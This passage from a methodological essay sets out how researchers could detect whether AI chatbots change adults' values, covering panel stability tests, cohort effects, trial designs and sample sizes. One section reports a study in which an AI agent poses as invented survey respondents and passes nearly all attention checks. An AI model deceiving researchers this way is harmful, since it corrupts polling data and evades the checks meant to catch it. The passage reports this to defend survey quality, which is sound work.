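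Their remedy is bounding, which means assuming a limit on the size or direction of one effect and working out what that implies for the others. If researchers assume that ageing adds between 0 and 0.05 points a year, *P* must be between 0.15 and 0.20, and *C* between 0.20 and 0.25. These ranges are only as believable as the assumption, but readers can see it and try another.

*Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* adds that only the straight-line slopes of age, period and cohort effects cannot be separated, so sudden bends can still be informative. ChatGPT's release date is known, so researchers can look for a bend after it. Suppose people in their fifties gained 0.05 points a year in the decade before the release and 0.20 a year in the decade after. If ageing has the same effect in both decades, it cancels out, and the extra 0.15 points a year must come from something about the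 later period. The method would work badly for an effect that built up evenly over forty years, because that would look like an ordinary slope.

Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, so they also measure directly how stable individuals are at each age, and deaths or migration can't be mistaken for changes of mind. But a difference between cohorts could still be mistaken for an effect of AI persuasion. If 55-year-olds in 2030 are less stable than 55-year-olds were in 2010, they may belong to a cohort that was always more changeable. Researchers could check this by looking at how stable the same people were at 45.

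### Changed minds and cohort replacement

Even without separating all three effects, researchers can estimate how much of a shift in public opinion came from people changing their answers and how much from new people entering the population:

total change ≈ (trend within cohorts × years) + (difference per birth year × rise in average birth year)

Suppose that each cohort's support for a policy rises by 0.2 points a year on a 100-point scale, and that at any given time support is 0.2 points higher for each later year of birth. If the average birth year rises by 5 over a decade, then:

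total change ≈ (0.2 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) = 2 + 1 = 3 points

Two of the three points come from people changing their minds and one from replacement. The average birth year rises by only 5 in a decade, which means the population is ageing quickly. If the average age stayed the same, the average birth year would rise by 10, and replacement would contribute 2 points, as much as people changing their minds.

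The 2 points from changed minds could come entirely from younger adults, so they aren't necessarily evidence that older adults' settled values have become open to change again. If a quarter of adults are under 35 and gain 0.8 points a year while everyone else stays the same, the average gain across all adults is still 0.2 points a year. Researchers therefore need to repeat the calculation for cohorts that were already past 35 at the start, and compare their trend with the trend at the same ages before AI.

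### What the panel test can miss

In Kiley and Vaisey's three-survey test, the sign of lasting change is a rise in φ, the weight on the more recent of a person's two earlier answers. But a researcher who looked only at φ would miss a whole population shifting together or converging. If AI raised everyone's third answer by one point, the test's constant, α, would rise by 1 and φ wouldn't change. If everyone instead moved a fifth of the way towards the average before the third survey, differences between people would shrink by 20%, so β, the combined weight on the two earlier answers, might fall from .70 to .56, and φ again wouldn't change.

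Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge both gaps. Their conclusion about marijuana is weaker because the test can miss a shift in which all adults became a little more favourable. Convergence is also hard to identify from β alone, since careless answers lower it too. The standard deviation of the answers helps to separate the two, because convergence makes it smaller while added carelessness usually makes it larger.

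The later method by Vaisey and Kiley can allow the average answer to differ between surveys, so it can detect a shared shift. It still gives each person's settled disposition the same weight every time. To detect convergence as well, researchers could let that weight, λ (lambda), vary:

*y*(*t*) = α(*t*) + λ(*t*)·*U* + error

A falling λ would mean that people's settled differences matter less than they used to. Three surveys are barely enough to estimate these weights and leave little information for testing whether people are also updating, so a study of AI needs at least four.

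The test can also miss frequent change, which could be a serious problem for studying AI. Kiley and Vaisey warn that if people really change their views between every pair of surveys, the test can't distinguish them from people with fixed views who answer carelessly. Someone whose opinions follow this month's conversations with a chatbot could look like someone who wasn't paying attention. Asking part of the panel the same questions again after a month would help. Careless answers should be about as inconsistent after one month as after two years, whereas slowly changing opinions would be much more consistent after one month.

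Surveying people at short intervals can't replace a long study. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, repeated the test with about 400 people in Germany, who answered 47 questions three times, two to three months apart. They found lasting change on only four questions and no differences by age, but they note that having so few changes to examine gave them little chance of finding an age difference.

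A panel can also give a false impression of lasting change. Vaisey and Kiley could compare 176 questions across all three American panels. For 58 of them, the results favoured updating in at least one panel and settled dispositions in at least one other. These panels were run before chatbots were in wide use, so a single panel with more updating than usual would not be good evidence of an AI effect.

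Better questions reduce the number of people a panel needs. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in two-year stability from .93 to .88 between two groups of people over 35, each surveyed three times. With a single question that has a reliability of .55, they would need roughly 12,000 people in each group. Averaging three or four such questions about the same subject would raise reliability to about .8, and roughly 1,800 people per group would then be enough. (These figures assume bell-shaped opinions and errors that are unrelated from one survey to the next.)

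### Linking a change to AI

A long randomized trial would give the cleanest evidence, but researchers can't realistically keep a control group away from AI for ten years. Many would already be using chatbots, and others would read AI summaries in search results. It is more practical to randomly vary how the AI behaves. When participants ask for moral advice, half could get a chatbot that offers its own view, and half could get one that sets out the options and asks what matters to them. Both groups would keep a useful product, so fewer people would drop out. Such a trial would measure the effect of the chatbot's behaviour rather than of having AI at all.

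Encouragement designs leave the choice to participants. Researchers might offer a random half of non-users a free subscription and some lessons, and then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. If the offer raises use from 40% to 60%, only a fifth of the group has changed its behaviour, so:

average effect of the offer = 0.2 × effect on people who started because of it

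Such trials are expensive because the number of participants needed rises with the square of the reduction in the effect. This trial would need 25 times as many people as one in which everybody followed instructions.

Researchers can also pay some users to abstain from AI, but this is a better test of temporary influence than of lasting change. Someone whose values changed during three years of conversations with AI wouldn't necessarily change back during a month without them. Finding no difference after the month between abstainers and people who kept using AI could mean that AI had no effect, or that its effect had lasted.

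The same problem applies when people lose access to a model. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. A comparison with neighbouring countries might have detected short-lived effects, but not the effects of years of use, because hardly anyone had used ChatGPT for more than four months by then. A longer withdrawal would be useful mainly if researchers already knew that the model had changed people's values and wanted to see whether the change reversed.

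Staggered availability is more promising for studying how AI shapes the young. If schools in different regions adopt the same AI tutor in different years, researchers can compare students who started just before and just after each change, much as Cantoni and colleagues did with Chinese textbooks. They would have to check that students' values in early-adopting regions weren't already changing differently. Students who use other chatbots at home would also make the difference in exposure between the groups smaller. The number of regions limits the precision, since 50,000 students in two regions still provide only one comparison between regions.

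AI companies could produce much better evidence at little cost by randomizing who gets model updates first. For example, a company that planned to change how its chatbot discusses moral questions could give the new version to a random half of consenting users six months before the rest. If everyone gets the update on the same day, researchers can only compare heavy users with light users, who differ in other ways.

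All of these designs compare people who have more contact with AI, or a particular kind of AI, to people who have less. If a participant changes her values after talking to a chatbot and then persuades friends in the control group to change theirs, the trial would understate AI's effect on the population. Randomizing whole schools or towns would capture more of this indirect influence, but the trial would need many of them.

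### How large a trial needs to be

The only estimate of persuasion during ordinary use is the 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues measured in their eight-week experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold for significance, the number of people in each of two equal groups has to be:

people per group = 2 × 2.8² × (1 − *R*²) / effect²

Detecting an effect of 0.034 without earlier answers requires 15.68 / 0.034², or about 13,600 people per group. Asking people the same questions beforehand can reduce this number considerably, depending on *R*², the share of the variation in final answers that earlier answers explain.

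| Earlier information | Variation explained | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13,600 |
| One question, two years before | 26% | 10,000 |
| Three or four questions, two years before | 55% | 6,100 |
| Reliable questions in several recent surveys | 80% | 2,700 |

The middle rows use the reliabilities above and a two-year stability of .93. The last row is ambitious but plausible. Background information explained about three-quarters of the variation in the eight-week experiment, judging by the precision of its comparison between open conversation and no persuasion. Such information explains less of the variation as a trial goes on and the earlier answers go out of date. If ten-year stability is .7, even a good set of questions would explain only about 31% of the variation after ten years, and the trial would need about 9,300 people per group.

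To learn about adult reopening, researchers would need all of these people to be over 35, and would need to detect whatever effect remained after the conversations stopped. If only 14% of the 0.034 standard deviation effect remained, as in the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would be about 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 140,000 people per group, even if earlier answers explained 80% of the variation. Only an AI company or a government could run a trial that large. A university team would do better to test a more sustained influence, such as years of personal advice, which might have an effect large enough to detect.

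### AI-written survey answers

AI may have written some of the survey answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person. The agent remembers its earlier answers and makes typing errors that suit that person's supposed education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. In seven national polls before the 2024 American election, between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led.

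Answers like these could imitate any of the effects in question. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its survey methods, says that AI simulations of public opinion stereotype groups and understate disagreement. If AI-written answers do the same, members of a cohort would appear to be converging. In a panel, AI-written answers could look like adult reopening. Suppose 5% of members let AI answer the latest survey for them, and its answers are unrelated to their own earlier ones. Estimated stability since the previous survey would fall from .93 to .88. If the AI then gave consistent answers in later surveys, the change would appear to last.

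The best evidence suggests that contamination is still low. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had completed on Prolific. Participants had used ChatGPT for only 1% of these tasks, and the share had not risen in more than three years. About 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the cases.

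Two details make that 1% a bigger problem for research on AI and values. More than half of the assisted submissions included a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference. The odds that a participant used ChatGPT on a task also about doubled with each standard deviation of daily ChatGPT use. Contamination therefore rises with exposure, which is what researchers want to study. If the share of AI-written answers were one percentage point higher among heavy users than light users, and those answers leaned one way by a full standard deviation, the groups would appear to differ by 0.01 standard deviations, nearly a third of the effect in the eight-week experiment.

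Fully automated respondents also seem rare so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies appeared to be automated, compared with about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the test and supplied the detection tool, which Westwood says outsiders can't check. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that a bot can complete one survey much more easily than it can keep up a believable identity on a panel that monitors its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their argument is sound, and it is a reason to prefer long-running panels to one-off online polls.

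### False signals among the young

People can fake survey answers without AI, and they distort results most among adults under 30, the age group where researchers would look for a new kind of cohort. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 people who had volunteered online. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. Respondents who failed trap questions like this were especially likely to say they were under 30, though many of these claims were probably false. Removing these respondents helped, but matching people to voter records made the results worse, because it mostly excluded genuine respondents who didn't want to give their names.

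Such answers have already created false generational trends. In 2023 an online poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that when a randomly selected panel was asked the same question, 3% of under-30s agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

*The Quiet Revival* claimed that churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 in Britain had risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, according to Fowle in the magazine Premier Christianity. The polls behind it were large, with 19,101 and 13,146 adults, according to Lamb of CNN. But the polling company YouGov later found apparently fraudulent answers, and the Bible Society withdrew the report. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) found no such rise in a survey that selects people at random from postal addresses, where 4%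 of people under 35 attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, compared with 5% in 2017.

Recruiting a survey panel from randomly selected addresses keeps out people who invent identities to earn money, but members can still ask a chatbot for help. Members of Pew's panel have little reason to, since they take fewer than two surveys a month on average and receive about $11 for each. Interviewing a random subset of members face to face would show whether their answers differ from the ones other members give online.

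### Other false alarms

Taking part in a panel can itself change people's answers. Someone asked to rank security against freedom may think about it afterwards, or discuss it with a chatbot, and answer differently next time. Others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Kiley and Vaisey don't treat changes from further thought as a problem, because they count any lasting change, whatever caused it. Researchers studying AI's influence do need to account for the effects of taking part. They can measure them by adding new people at each survey and comparing their first answers with those that long-standing members give in the same survey.

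People's values may already have been changing before they started using chatbots heavily. A man who divorces at 52 might reconsider what he wants from life and start asking an AI for advice at the same time. Comparing him with a happily married non-user would attribute the effects of the divorce to the AI. Researchers need several surveys from before he became a heavy user, to see when his values began to change, and a comparison with recently divorced people who don't use chatbots heavily.

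Wars, recessions and elections affect both chatbot users and non-users, but not always equally. The effect of a chatbot should be more specific. People should change most on the subjects they discuss with it, in the direction its answers lean, and that direction should change if a new version leans differently. Researchers can also ask a few questions on which the chatbot has no consistent lean. If heavy users change just as much on those, something other than the chatbot's influence is probably responsible.

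### A minimum design

A credible study needs a panel survey that follows the population and a separate randomized trial that tests whether AI persuasion changes people's values. Researchers should select panel members at random from a list of addresses and ask them the same three or four questions on each subject every year. The questions should cover basic values as well as policy attitudes. Researchers should also measure AI use from the conversations of members who agree to donate them.

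About a fifth of Americans over 35 use a chatbot daily, judging by Pew's figures. To detect a difference of 0.05 in stability between these daily users and others over 35, the panel would need to retain about 5,600 people in that age group. It should also add about 1,600 people aged 16 to 24 every few years, enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between one new cohort and the next. The smaller effects of the Chinese textbooks were that size. Because 35 is an arbitrary cut-off, the analysis should use a range of cut-offs, as Kiley and Vaisey did by testing every age from 20 to 45.

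The trial should randomly vary a chatbot's behaviour for at least a year, with about 6,100 consenting adults over 35 in each group, and survey them at least twice after the difference in behaviour ends. Before either study begins, the researchers should publish what they would count as reopening. A reasonable standard would be that the stability of values among people over 35 falls by at least .05, the changes persist in two later surveys and are larger among heavier users, and the trial shows an effect in the same direction. A lasting shift of comparable size in this age group's average values should also count.

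If the panel began in 2027, its surveys from 2027, 2029 and 2031 would give the first estimate of how stable adults' values are, and surveys in 2032 and 2033 would show whether the changes had lasted. Older panels in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands could give an earlier indication, because they already have years of answers from before ChatGPT and only need to add good questions about AI use. Convergence at 1% a year would take about five years to detect in a panel of this size. The effect on young people would take longest to measure, because someone who is 18 in 2027 will not turn 35 until 2044.
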